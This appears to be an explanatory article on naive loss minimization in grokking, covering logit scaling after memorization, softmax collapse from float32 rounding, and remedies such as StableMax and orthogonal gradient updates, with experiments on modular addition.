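# Lucas Prieto on naive loss minimization: how networks lower their loss by scaling logits after memorization

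## Training after the data have been memorized

In naive loss minimization, a neural network that already classifies every training example correctly keeps lowering its loss, or measured error, by scaling up its logits. These are the scores it assigns to the possible answers, and scaling them up does not change which answer it gives. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named the pattern in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* and proposed it as the explanation for the delay in grokking, in which a network begins to answer unseen questions correctly long after it has memorized its training examples. Researchers first reported this delay in 2022. Most of the paper's experiments use a small arithmetic task.

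### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer.

Training needs a finer measure than whether a prediction is right or wrong. The softmax function provides one by turning the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The softmax cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is 4.6 when that probability is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0 when it is 1.

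Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the network produces the logits (2, 0, 0).

| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.787 | −0.213 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.1065 | 0.1065 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.1065 | 0.1065 |

The answer is correct because the first logit is the largest, but the loss is still −ln 0.787, or 0.24. The last column shows how fast the loss would change if each logit rose slightly. This rate is the probability minus 1 for the correct class and the probability for every other class. Raising the first logit or lowering the other two would therefore reduce the loss further, even though the answer is already correct.

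In exact arithmetic, this reduction can continue indefinitely, even after accuracy reaches 100%. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) write the same loss in terms of the logit margin m. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). In the example, it is 2 − ln(1 + 1), or 1.31. The loss equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is above zero for every finite margin and falls as the margin grows. At a margin of 10, the loss is about 0.000045.

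### Gradient descent, Adam and weight decay

The logits depend on the input and on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers by which each layer multiplies the signals it receives. Training searches for weights that give a low loss. In gradient descent, the computer calculates the gradient, which lists the rate at which the average training loss would change as each weight increases. It then changes the weights slightly by subtracting the gradient times a constant, the learning rate. Prieto and colleagues use full-batch training, where every step uses the whole training set, so each step is also one epoch, a complete pass through the data.

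Plain gradient descent becomes very slow once the loss is close to zero, because the gradient is then tiny. Most grokking experiments use Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. Adam divides the first average by the sum of the second's square root and a very small constant ε, so a weight with a small gradient still changes by a roughly normal amount. A network trained with Adam can therefore keep changing substantially long after it has fitted its training data.

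The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the network's weights. A network with only two weights, 3 and 4, would have a weight norm of 5. Weight decay counters growth in the norm by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each training step. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, adds Adam's normalized gradient to the weight times a decay parameter, multiplies the sum by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay parameter of 1, both common in grokking experiments, weight decay shrinks each weight by a thousandth per step. Without gradient updates to offset this, a weight would shrink by about 63% in 1,000 steps.

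Weight decay is a kind of regularization, a change to training that discourages a network from merely fitting its training data, usually to improve performance on new data. In the experiments below, weight decay often determines whether a network eventually generalizes.

### Grokking and addition modulo 113

Power, Burda and colleagues first described the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in the blanks in tables for operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. They compare the task to solving a Sudoku. Because the network received each number as an abstract symbol, it had no information that 6 follows 5, for instance, and could learn about a symbol only from the equations containing it.

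Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect only near 1,000,000. Test loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again. Anyone watching it rise would ordinarily have concluded that the network was overfitting and stopped the run.

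Prieto and colleagues use addition modulo 113 for their main results. They add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They train on 40% of them, about 5,100 pairs, and test on the rest. They encode each number as a one-hot vector, which has 113 entries, with a 1 at the number's position and 0 everywhere else. The output has 113 classes, one for each possible result, so random guessing would score just under 1%.

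Prieto and colleagues use two types of network. The first is a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers, with two hidden layers of 200 units each. With 226 inputs and 113 outputs, its weight matrices contain 107,800 weights, or about 21 for every training pair. That is more than enough capacity to store the answers one by one without finding any rule that connects them. The second is a single-layer transformer, close to the one in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Many later studies adopted that paper's version of the task.

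Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until it climbed to near 100% after around 10,000 epochs. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public training run with the same task and training share, the network passed 99% accuracy on its training pairs at epoch 136. The delay varies a good deal between runs. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Chopra (2026) trained transformers on modular arithmetic. All of them memorized their data within 250 steps, and those that later generalized reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

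The late rise in accuracy reflects a change in what the network computes. Nanda and colleagues found that their trained transformer represents each number as a set of rotations around a circle. It combines the rotations for the two inputs and gets the sum from the result. This works for every pair, including those absent from training. The rotations use only a few frequencies. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed those frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95%.

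### Two puzzles

The network can represent the solution and the task is learnable, yet training runs for thousands of steps before the network generalizes. During that time, the only visible improvement is in a training loss that is already tiny. Slow learning in general cannot explain the delay. Power and colleagues varied the amount of training data drawn from a table of permutations of five objects. When the training share was around 25 to 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. The time to memorization stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to shorten with less data.

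Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot vectors with short codes, assigning each number a random string of 14 binary digits. The operation was still addition modulo 113, but the data became harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together without any regularization. The delay in generalization therefore cannot come from modular addition alone, and it appears when the form of the input makes memorization easy.

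The second puzzle concerns weight decay. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalization, compared with most other changes they tried. Yet their long training run on division generalized without weight decay, with half of the table available for training. On smaller training sets, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, and the perceptron that Prieto and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs without weight decay stayed at chance on the test pairs.

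Earlier work had paid less attention to the range between these cases. Prieto and colleagues found that with somewhat more training data and no weight decay, test accuracy begins to rise and then abruptly stops improving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network needs weight decay to find a general solution in the first place, because these networks had already started to find one before something halted their progress.

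Before 2025, most explanations of grokking focused on how weight decay affects the size or simplicity of the solution. Several groups had shown that grokking can occur without regularization, but they used shallow networks with a squared-error loss, which penalizes outputs for overshooting their target as well as for falling short. Their results did not explain why deeper networks and networks trained with cross-entropy need weight decay to grok.

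### Prieto and his co-authors

Lucas Prieto is a doctoral researcher at Imperial College London, in the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), which supported the work. He studied computing science and mathematics in Glasgow and data science in Amsterdam, and worked as a research data scientist before his doctorate. In his STAI CDT student profile, *Lucas Prieto*, he describes his subject as extracting "interpretable and symbolic representations from noisy neural representations of data". He writes that being able to understand and trust AI systems could make new applications possible and reduce the risks of deploying systems that people do not fully understand. Grokking suits that interest because researchers can compare the same small network before and after it finds a rule.

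Melih Barsbey, a postdoctoral researcher, studies the trade-offs between making models compressible and making them robust, according to the CIRCLE Group's page. The two senior authors, Tolga Birdal and Pedro Mediano, are associate professors in Imperial's Department of Computing. Birdal leads the CIRCLE group and works on geometric machine learning and 3D computer vision (Imperial College London, *Dr Tolga Birdal*). Mediano's post is in neural computation (Imperial College London, *Dr Pedro Mediano*). The four presented the grokking paper as a poster at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

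Prieto and the same co-authors later turned to how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026). They find that weight decay favours arrangements in which related words, such as "December" and "Christmas", help to reconstruct one another. Modular addition reappears as an example of circular structure, but the main text does not return to naive loss minimization.

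Prieto and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that once a network fits all its training data, its gradient points mostly along a direction that scales up the logits without changing any prediction. They call this naive loss minimization and argue that it delays generalization. In their account, the logits of a network trained without regularization keep growing until a rounding error called softmax collapse stops learning. On small datasets, this often happens before test accuracy has improved at all.

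## Prieto's claim that the gradient turns to scaling the logits

Prieto and colleagues define a direction of naive loss minimization (NLM) as a change to the weights that lowers the total training loss and multiplies the logits for every possible input by the same constant c > 1. In symbols, f(θ + d; x) = c × f(θ; x), where θ is all the weights, d is the change, and f(θ; x) is the logits on an input x. No prediction changes, because the largest logit stays the largest.

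The loss can still fall a long way. The table scales up the logits (2, 0, 0) from the earlier example.

| Logits | Loss if the first class is correct | Loss if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.036 | 4.04 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 0.0007 | 8.00 |
| (18, 0, 0) | 0.00000003 | 18.00 |

For the 0.00000003 in the last row, a computer working in float32, the usual 32-bit number format, returns exactly 0.

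The right-hand column shows why memorization is the turning point. As all the logits grow in proportion, the loss on an example changes at a rate set by the average logit, weighted by the softmax probabilities, minus the correct class's logit. If the correct logit is the largest, the average lies below it and the loss falls. If another logit is larger, scaling can lower the loss at first when the example is close to being classified correctly, but the probability soon concentrates on the wrong class and the loss rises without limit. Scaling can reduce a correctly classified example's loss only by the small amount that remains, so a few misclassified examples are enough to keep the logits from growing. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, further scaling no longer raises the loss on any of them.

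Unlike the training loss, the test loss rises as the logits are scaled up, because most test answers are still wrong at that point and scaling increases the loss on confident errors. This fits the long rise in test loss that Power and colleagues recorded while test accuracy barely changed.

### From larger logits to larger weights

Training changes the logits by adjusting the weights, and Prieto and colleagues link the two through positive homogeneity. A network is positively homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its logits by c^L, where L is the number of layers of weights. Perceptrons with ReLU units have this property if they contain no biases, the adjustable constants that units add to their weighted sums. A ReLU unit outputs 0 if its weighted sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum unchanged, so doubling the sum doubles the output.

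Adding αθ to the weights increases each one by the same proportion α and therefore multiplies the logits by (1 + α)^L. The perceptron in the main experiments has three weight matrices. Without biases, increasing every weight by 1% would increase its logits by about 3%, and doubling the weights would multiply them by eight. Multiplying the weights by just 2.08 would take the logits from (2, 0, 0) to (18, 0, 0). The direction of the weights is thus an NLM direction for a homogeneous network that has memorized its data.

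Whether gradient descent moves that way follows from Euler's identity for homogeneous functions. Differentiating f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x) with respect to c, and then setting c to 1, gives

θ · ∇f(θ; x) = L × f(θ; x)

for each logit. The left side multiplies each weight by the logit's rate of change with respect to that weight and adds up the results. Combining this with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss gives

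−θ · ∇Loss = L × the average over training examples of (correct logit − probability-weighted average logit).

The bracket is the quantity from the scaling argument with its sign reversed. After memorization, it is positive for every example. With L = 3, the logits (2, 0, 0) contribute 3 × (2 − 1.57), or about 1.28. The negative gradient therefore always has a component along the weights, so every plain gradient step makes the weight vector longer.

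The identity implies that this component is positive, but it could still be tiny compared with the rest of the gradient, so the claim that it dominates is empirical.

### Biases and skip connections

Biases break the simple scaling rule. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a two-layer ReLU network with a bias in each layer. If every parameter grows by a factor of √2, the signal that passes through both layers doubles, but the output bias grows only by √2. Doubling the whole output requires scaling the output bias by 2 and every other parameter by √2.

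Kunin and colleagues call networks of this kind quasi-homogeneous. The class also includes networks with skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards, and normalization layers, which reset the size of the signal. A version of Euler's identity still holds if each parameter is weighted in proportion to its own growth rate. These networks therefore also have an NLM direction, but it is no longer the direction of the weights.

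Prieto and colleagues use a shorter argument for such cases. The last layer multiplies the final hidden signals by its weights and adds a bias if it has one, so multiplying that layer's parameters by c multiplies every logit by c, whatever the earlier layers contain. They leave a formal treatment of quasi-homogeneous networks to future work.

For transformers, they rely on a proof by Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, that transformers are approximately homogeneous. Merrill and colleagues also examined 104 checkpoints of T5, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. Its weight norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and its weights increasingly kept the same direction from one checkpoint to the next. This is weaker support for NLM than it may seem, because steps of constant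 length at right angles to the weights would make the norm grow at the same rate.

### How closely the updates follow the weights

Prieto and colleagues tested the claim directly by measuring the cosine similarity between the parameter updates and the NLM direction, layer by layer, in perceptrons with and without biases and in a one-layer transformer. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Soon after memorization, the updates lined up with the weights. Alignment was strongest in the later layers and reached 0.9 in the output layers. In the transformer, alignment was substantial in the perceptron block, but stronger in the matrices on either side of it, which convert symbols into internal signals and signals into logits.

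Chance cannot produce such values. The perceptron's output layer has 22,600 weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.007. The networks with biases behaved much like those without. (The paper's caption and main text disagree about which plot shows which, but the two are so similar that little depends on it.)

Even at a similarity of 0.9, the part of the update perpendicular to the weights is 44% as long as the whole update, and that part can change what the layer computes.

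The measurement also uses updates rather than the gradients that the claim is about. In plain gradient descent the two point along the same line, but Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its updates can point elsewhere. Measuring layer by layer is less of a problem, because enlarging any one layer of a network without biases scales the logits. But the layer-by-layer values do not show how much of the whole network's update goes into scaling.

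### The objection from margin theory

Several years earlier, theorists had proved that gradients align with weights and drawn a more favourable conclusion. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For each training example, Lyu and Li take the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit. The normalized margin is the smallest of these gaps divided by the weight norm to the power L. Because the division cancels the effect of scaling, this margin can rise only if the weights change direction.

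Lyu and Li proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls, and it rises whenever the weights change direction. The loss tends to zero and the weight norm to infinity. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) showed that the weights also converge to a fixed direction and that, under a further smoothness condition, the angle between the weights and the negative gradient shrinks to zero.

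On this view, scaling the logits is useful because it concentrates training on the examples closest to an error. Suppose two examples in a two-class problem have margins of 4 and 5. The gradient on the first example's logits is about 2.7 times as large as on the second's. If the logits double, the margins become 8 and 10 and the ratio rises to 7.4. Meanwhile, the small part of the gradient that doesn't scale the logits keeps turning the weights towards a wider margin, so high alignment doesn't by itself show that useful learning has stopped.

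However, the theorems do not fully cover these networks. Ji and Telgarsky treat two-class problems and exclude biases and skip connections, and their smoothness condition rules out ordinary ReLU networks. A wider margin also does not guarantee better answers. Lyu and Li trained an image classifier on the handwritten digits of MNIST until its normalized margin had grown about 20-fold. It became more resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in the images, but its test accuracy went from 99.3% to 99.1%. That network already generalized well when the measurements began, so the result has limited bearing on a network whose test accuracy is still at chance.

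Plain gradient descent would also be too slow to be a practical route to generalization here, even with perfect arithmetic. Under a constant learning rate, the weight norm of a network with L layers eventually grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, raised to the power 1/L. With three layers, doubling the norm requires raising the number of steps to the eighth power, for example from a thousand to 10^24. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, cite an estimate of roughly 10^100 steps for grokking by gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

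Prieto and colleagues accept the theorems but argue that on real computers the growing logits cause softmax collapse, which stops the process early. Lyu and Li had already faced this problem in practice when their training loss fell to about 10^−882, far below what standard software could represent. They rewrote the calculation to track the loss relative to an estimate of its logarithm.

### Softmax collapse, step by step

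A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets its size. Float32 has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can hold numbers as small as 10^−38, but the next number it can hold above 1 is 1 + 2^−23, about 1.00000012. If a computer adds a positive number smaller than half that difference to 1, the result rounds back to 1. Prieto and colleagues call this an absorption error.

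With the logits (18, 0, 0) and the first class correct, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The software subtracts the largest logit from all three, which gives (0, −18, −18). This standard precaution keeps the exponentials from becoming too large to store.
2. The exponentials are 1, 0.000000015 and 0.000000015.
3. Their sum should be 1.00000003, but it rounds to 1.
4. The correct class's probability is 1 divided by 1, so the loss is −ln 1, or 0.
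5. The gradient on the correct logit is the probability minus 1, which is also 0. Its true value is −0.00000003.

In this state, called softmax collapse, the gradients on the two wrong logits remain nonzero because the software never adds them to 1. Training can still push those logits down slightly, but the example no longer provides a gradient to raise the correct one. Liu and colleagues later linked this imbalance to further growth in the weights.

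Barron and colleagues express the threshold as a logit margin equal to the number of significant binary digits times ln 2. The same rule gives the value for float16.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Margin at which collapse begins |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 |

Liu and colleagues put the float32 threshold at about 16. They base this on the full gap between 1 and the next float32 number, but rounding to the nearest number absorbs a term added to 1 only if the term is smaller than half that gap. The margin in the example is 18 − ln 2, or about 17.3, which is above the threshold either way.

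Extra digits of precision help little. Float64 has more than twice as many digits as float32, but because the softmax uses exponentials, they only let the margin grow to slightly more than double before collapse sets in.

### Evidence that collapse stops learning

Collapse affects examples individually, so a network can keep learning from those still below the threshold. Prieto and colleagues trained perceptrons on addition modulo 113 without regularization and measured the share of training examples in collapse at every epoch. They repeated the runs with different softmax precision and different amounts of training data.

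Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began. When there was enough data for generalization to start, collapse began later in float64 than in float32, and the network reached a higher test accuracy. In float16, collapse began earlier than in float32 and test accuracy ended lower. Collapse also began earlier with less training data, which would be expected if smaller datasets are easier to memorize. With 40% of the pairs, the network collapsed before test accuracy changed.

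The change of precision is the most informative part of this experiment because it shifts when progress stops without altering the task or the network. That is hard to explain if the network had simply learned all it could. The 40% case is less conclusive, because the network did not generalize even with float64. Collapse may still have come too soon, or something else may have prevented generalization. Prieto and colleagues address this case with StableMax, their replacement for the softmax.

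They also induced the failure artificially by taking a network on course to generalize and removing the gradient on the correct class from epoch 6,000 onwards. Its test accuracy stopped rising, much as it had in the runs with natural collapse, while an untouched copy went on to generalize. But they removed the gradient by multiplying the correct class's logit by 0 at each step, which also changes the probabilities. Logits of (18, 0, 0) become (0, 0, 0), so each wrong class receives a probability of one third and a gradient millions of times larger than in real collapse. The run therefore doesn't establish that the missing gradient alone stopped the learning.

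Prieto and colleagues found the same halt with stochastic gradient descent when they divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient at each step, so Adam is not the cause of the pattern. When they replaced PyTorch's official log-softmax routine with a simple one of their own, networks kept learning for a while after the loss had reached exactly 0. This also suggests that the halt depends on the gradient rather than on the loss value.

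Rounding can also stop learning by cancelling updates to the weights. Near 0.1, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.0000000075 apart. With a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of 0.000001 gives an update of 0.000000001, which is too small to change a weight of 0.1. Prieto and colleagues observed this in a perceptron trained by plain gradient descent on 30% of the pairs. As the gradient shrank, a growing share of the updates left their weights unchanged, although the number of gradients that were exactly zero stayed stable. Adam largely avoids the problem by enlarging small gradients, but the updates shrink again when its constant ε is large compared with the gradients. In some runs, this ended learning before softmax collapse did.

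## Whether logit scaling causes the delay

Prieto and colleagues claim that softmax collapse stops learning and that logit scaling delays generalization even when softmax has not collapsed. Either claim could be true without the other, so they designed a separate test for each. They test the first by replacing softmax with StableMax, which lets the logits grow without collapse, and the second with ⊥Grad, an update rule that removes the scaling.

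### Growth without collapse

StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function s that rises in a straight line for positive logits:

StableMax(x_i) = s(x_i) / Σ_j s(x_j), where s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

The rest of the loss is unchanged. For the logits (18, 0, 0), s gives 19, 1 and 1, so the probability is 19/21 and the loss is 0.10, whereas softmax in float32 gave exactly 0. Scaling still reduces the loss, since doubling the logits lowers it to 0.05, but the wrong classes' terms stay large enough to affect the sum. With logits of (x, −x, −x), collapse in float32 begins at an x of about 5,800, compared with about 8.7 under softmax.

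Prieto and colleagues trained their perceptron with this loss on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, without regularization. The network generalized with StableMax, whereas it had stayed at chance with softmax. It also generalized with StableMax on sparse parity, where the network must decide whether a few positions in a long binary string hold an odd or even number of 1s. The output weights of the network trained on addition were concentrated in a few frequencies, as in the solution Nanda and colleagues found, although Prieto and colleagues call this check superficial.

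Generalization still came well after memorization. Avoiding collapse had cured the failure to generalize and left the delay in place.

Two other remedies worked less well. Dividing the logits by 100,000 before the softmax only postponed collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1, prevented collapse, but the network never generalized fully. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to a bias that label smoothing introduces.

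StableMax has a similar weakness as a test, because it changes the loss function along with the arithmetic. As an example's margin grows, its gradient shrinks exponentially under softmax but far more slowly under StableMax. Examples the network has already fitted therefore keep a much larger influence on training with StableMax.

Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test, keeping the ordinary cross-entropy loss and correcting only how it was computed. Their code sums the wrong classes' exponentials separately and passes the total to a routine that computes ln(1 + x) accurately for tiny x, which avoids losing the total to rounding when it is added to 1. They trained two-layer perceptrons without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. The standard and corrected versions matched until about step 1,250, when test accuracy was 61%. The margin then reached the float32 threshold. In the standard version,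 the loss spiked and test accuracy fell to 23%. In the corrected version, test accuracy rose to 85% while the logits kept growing.

This is the best evidence for the first claim because only the rounding differed. It also indicates that collapse can undo progress as well as halt it. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay and Adam's default ε, StableMax averaged 97.3% test accuracy, slightly below the corrected loss's 100%. The final margins were about 3,200 for StableMax and about 18 for the corrected loss.

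### Removing the scaling direction

⊥Grad, or OrthoGrad, subtracts from the gradient the part that lies along the current weights:

θ_new = θ − η∇⊥Loss, where ∇⊥Loss = ∇Loss − [(θ · ∇Loss) / (θ · θ)] θ

and η is the learning rate. Suppose a network has only the weights (3, 4) and the gradient is (−2, −1). The bracket is −10/25, or −0.4, so the part along the weights is (−1.2, −1.6) and the projected gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Its dot product with the weights is 0, as intended.

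The projected step still lowers the loss. For a small step, the loss changes by −η times the dot product of the full gradient and the projected one. The full gradient is the projected part plus a part at right angles to it, so this dot product is the squared length of the projected part. In the example, the loss falls by 1 × η, compared with 5 × η for an ordinary gradient step. ⊥Grad therefore makes one fifth of the immediate improvement, but its step turns the weights instead of lengthening them.

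Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, proved that for a sufficiently smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, the rule converges to a point where the gradient is parallel to the weights. The projection then removes the whole gradient, so the weights stop changing. In a homogeneous network, a small step from that point can lower the loss only by scaling the logits.

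⊥Grad greatly shortened the delay. Prieto and colleagues trained a transformer on subtraction modulo 113 with ⊥SGD, the ⊥Grad version of stochastic gradient descent. It reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations without weight decay. They also compared ⊥Grad with a range of weight-decay settings for a perceptron on modular addition. Stronger decay shortened the delay up to a point, but a setting of 8 kept the network from generalizing fully. The network trained with ⊥Grad generalized faster than the one with the best weight-decay setting. Its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time, while the networks with weight decay all memorized the training data before they generalized.

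These runs support the second claim more directly than the StableMax experiments do, but some of the speed of ⊥SGD could come from larger steps in the directions that remain after projection. According to Hedges, the published implementation rescales the projected gradient to the length of the original one, a step missing from the formula above. If the gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the weights, rescaling multiplies the projected gradient by 2.3, and at 0.99 by 7. Hedges compared the versions with and without rescaling on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found no significant difference over ten seeds (repetitions from different random starting points). However, that task has no grokking delay to shorten, so the comparison does not settle whether rescaling contributes to the speedup on modular arithmetic.

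### Penalties on the logits, and squared error

Another way to limit scaling is to penalize large logits directly. When Prieto and colleagues added the length of the logit vector to the loss, the network grokked without any other regularization.

Success with a logit penalty is weak evidence that scaling was only delaying a network that would have generalized anyway, because the penalty can also change which solution training reaches. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) show this in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, a theoretical study of linear classifiers on data in which one direction determines the answer and all the others are noise. Any convex penalty on the logits gives each example a finite best logit, so scaling the logits indefinitely no longer lowers the loss. When the number of input dimensions is between half the number of examples and the full number, the unpenalized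 classifier overfits permanently, while the penalized one overfits first and then reaches perfect test accuracy. The delay grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero, so the penalty affects both which solution the classifier reaches and how soon. How far this analysis applies to deep networks is an open question.

Squared error is a natural comparison because scaling up the logits soon stops lowering the loss. If the target is (1, 0, 0), the logits (1, 0, 0) give an error of 0 and doubling them gives an error of 1. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain earlier reports of grokking without regularization in shallow networks. But they found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same setting, so something other than logit scaling must have prevented it.

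They also tried multiplying the logits by a fixed constant. In shallow networks with squared error, this lengthened or shortened the delay. In deeper networks, and in networks with cross-entropy and no regularization, it changed when memorization happened, but no value of the constant produced grokking.

### Holding the weight norm fixed

In all these experiments, intervening on the logits could also have changed how the weights grew. Truong (2026) separated the two effects in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* He trained perceptrons with one hidden layer on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59 and modulo 97, using cross-entropy, AdamW and a weight decay of 1, with 12 seeds per setting. From step 500, he rescaled the weight matrices after each update to keep their combined norm at a chosen value. The baseline was the norm at which networks trained without this rescaling had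 generalized.

A higher norm produces larger logits, so Truong added a second control. He divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, before they entered the loss. Because the temperature is not a weight, it does not change the norm. He measured the logit scale as the average length of the divided logit vector at generalization, which he defined as the first step with at least 90% test accuracy.

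| Weight norm | Temperature | Modulus 59: step of generalization | Modulus 59: logit scale | Modulus 97: step of generalization | Modulus 97: logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 3,675 | 23.9 | 1,775 | 31.7 |
| 15% higher | 1.00 | 12,600 | 34.3 | 6,050 | 43.0 |
| 15% higher | 1.15 | 9,100 | 29.5 | 4,200 | 38.8 |
| 15% higher | 1.30 | 6,825 | 26.5 | 3,050 | 35.1 |
| 15% higher | 1.50 | 4,700 | 23.1 | 2,188 | 31.5 |
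| 15% higher | 1.70 | 3,450 | 20.9 | 1,762 | 29.1 |

Raising the norm by 15% made generalization take 3.4 times as long at both moduli, and a temperature of 1.7 brought the time back to slightly below the baseline. That temperature overcorrects, since it pushes the logit scale below its baseline value. Truong therefore interpolated to the point where the logit scales match, and found that the temperature removed 83% of the added delay at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. At modulus 59, generalization still came at about step 5,170, roughly 40% later than the baseline.

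Truong then combined four norms with three temperatures. The logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the generalization time, and adding the norm explained only another 1 to 2%. He cautions that the logit scale in this analysis is itself an outcome of training, so the causal argument depends on the temperature runs.

Temperature did not simply speed up training, since at modulus 59 memorization took 175 steps at a temperature of 1 and 200 at 1.7. Truong writes that the clamp on the norm began before memorization, but these times put its start about 300 steps after, so the test bears only on the period after memorization, which is the period in dispute. The rescaling did not cause the delay either. Truong copied networks at step 800 and continued training them with their norms clamped at different values. At modulus 59, copies held at their current norm took 7,200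 more steps to generalize, and copies held 15% higher took about 24,200.

Under squared error, the logit scale stayed near its baseline at every temperature. Raising the norm still made generalization take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, so under that loss the norm must delay generalization by some means other than the logit scale.

Two of Truong's side experiments fit the logit-scaling explanation less well. In the first, he shifted weight from the input layer to the output layer while keeping the total norm fixed. The generalization time at modulus 59 varied by a factor of up to 2.2, although the logit scale barely changed over much of that range. In the second, raising the norm and the temperature in a transformer had the expected effects on the delay, but the measured logit scale did not track them. It was 208 in baseline runs that generalized near step 1,240, and 165 in runs with a higher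 norm that needed about 16,100 steps. Truong considers the measure too noisy in the transformer to calculate a recovery.

### Delay without collapse, and collapse without failure

Truong also repeated his two highest-norm settings at modulus 59 in float64. With the norm 15% above the baseline, no examples collapsed in either precision, and the networks generalized at about the same time in both. The delay was still more than three times as long as at the baseline, so large logits can hold back generalization without any rounding failure.

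With the norm 25% above the baseline, the float32 runs generalized at about step 25,400, even though 31% of their training examples were in collapse, while the float64 runs had not generalized by step 60,000. This is the reverse of what the collapse account predicts. Truong regards the float32 transition as spurious and leaves this setting out of his fits. But he also found that the time to generalization rises exponentially with the norm, and extending that curve to this setting gives roughly 25,000 to 27,000 steps, close to the float32 figure. It is unclear which precision gave the anomalous result. Either way, partial collapse does not always prevent generalization, at least in networks with weight decay and a fixed norm.

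The clamp also helps separate two parts of naive loss minimization: the movement of the weights along their own direction and the large logits that result. Because the clamp cancels any growth in the total norm at every step, such growth cannot explain the delay in these runs. It is reasonable to infer that the size of the logits matters more directly than movement along the weights. Truong did not measure the angle between gradient and weights, so the gradient may still have pointed mostly along them, with the clamp undoing that part of each step.

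Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) provide further evidence on logit size in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113 and fixed the length of both the final hidden signal and each class's output weights, so every logit lay between −τ and τ, where τ is a scale they chose. With weight decay and τ between 1 and 10, the networks generalized after 580 to 820 epochs on average. The average rose to 2,000 epochs at τ = 20 and 5,480 at τ = 50. At τ = 1, the correct class's probability cannot exceed about 6%, but all ten runs still generalized, so a network can find the rule without high confidence or a low loss.

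Without weight decay, 9 of 10 bounded runs generalized at a τ of 1, and all 10 did at a τ of 10. None generalized when Hampton and colleagues left either length free. But larger logits sometimes helped. In ordinary unbounded networks with weight decay, multiplying the logits by 10 raised the number of successful runs from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10 and halved the average time among successful runs. A fixed multiplier lets a network reach a given logit with smaller weights, which may matter when weight decay is strong.

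### Beyond the grokking tasks

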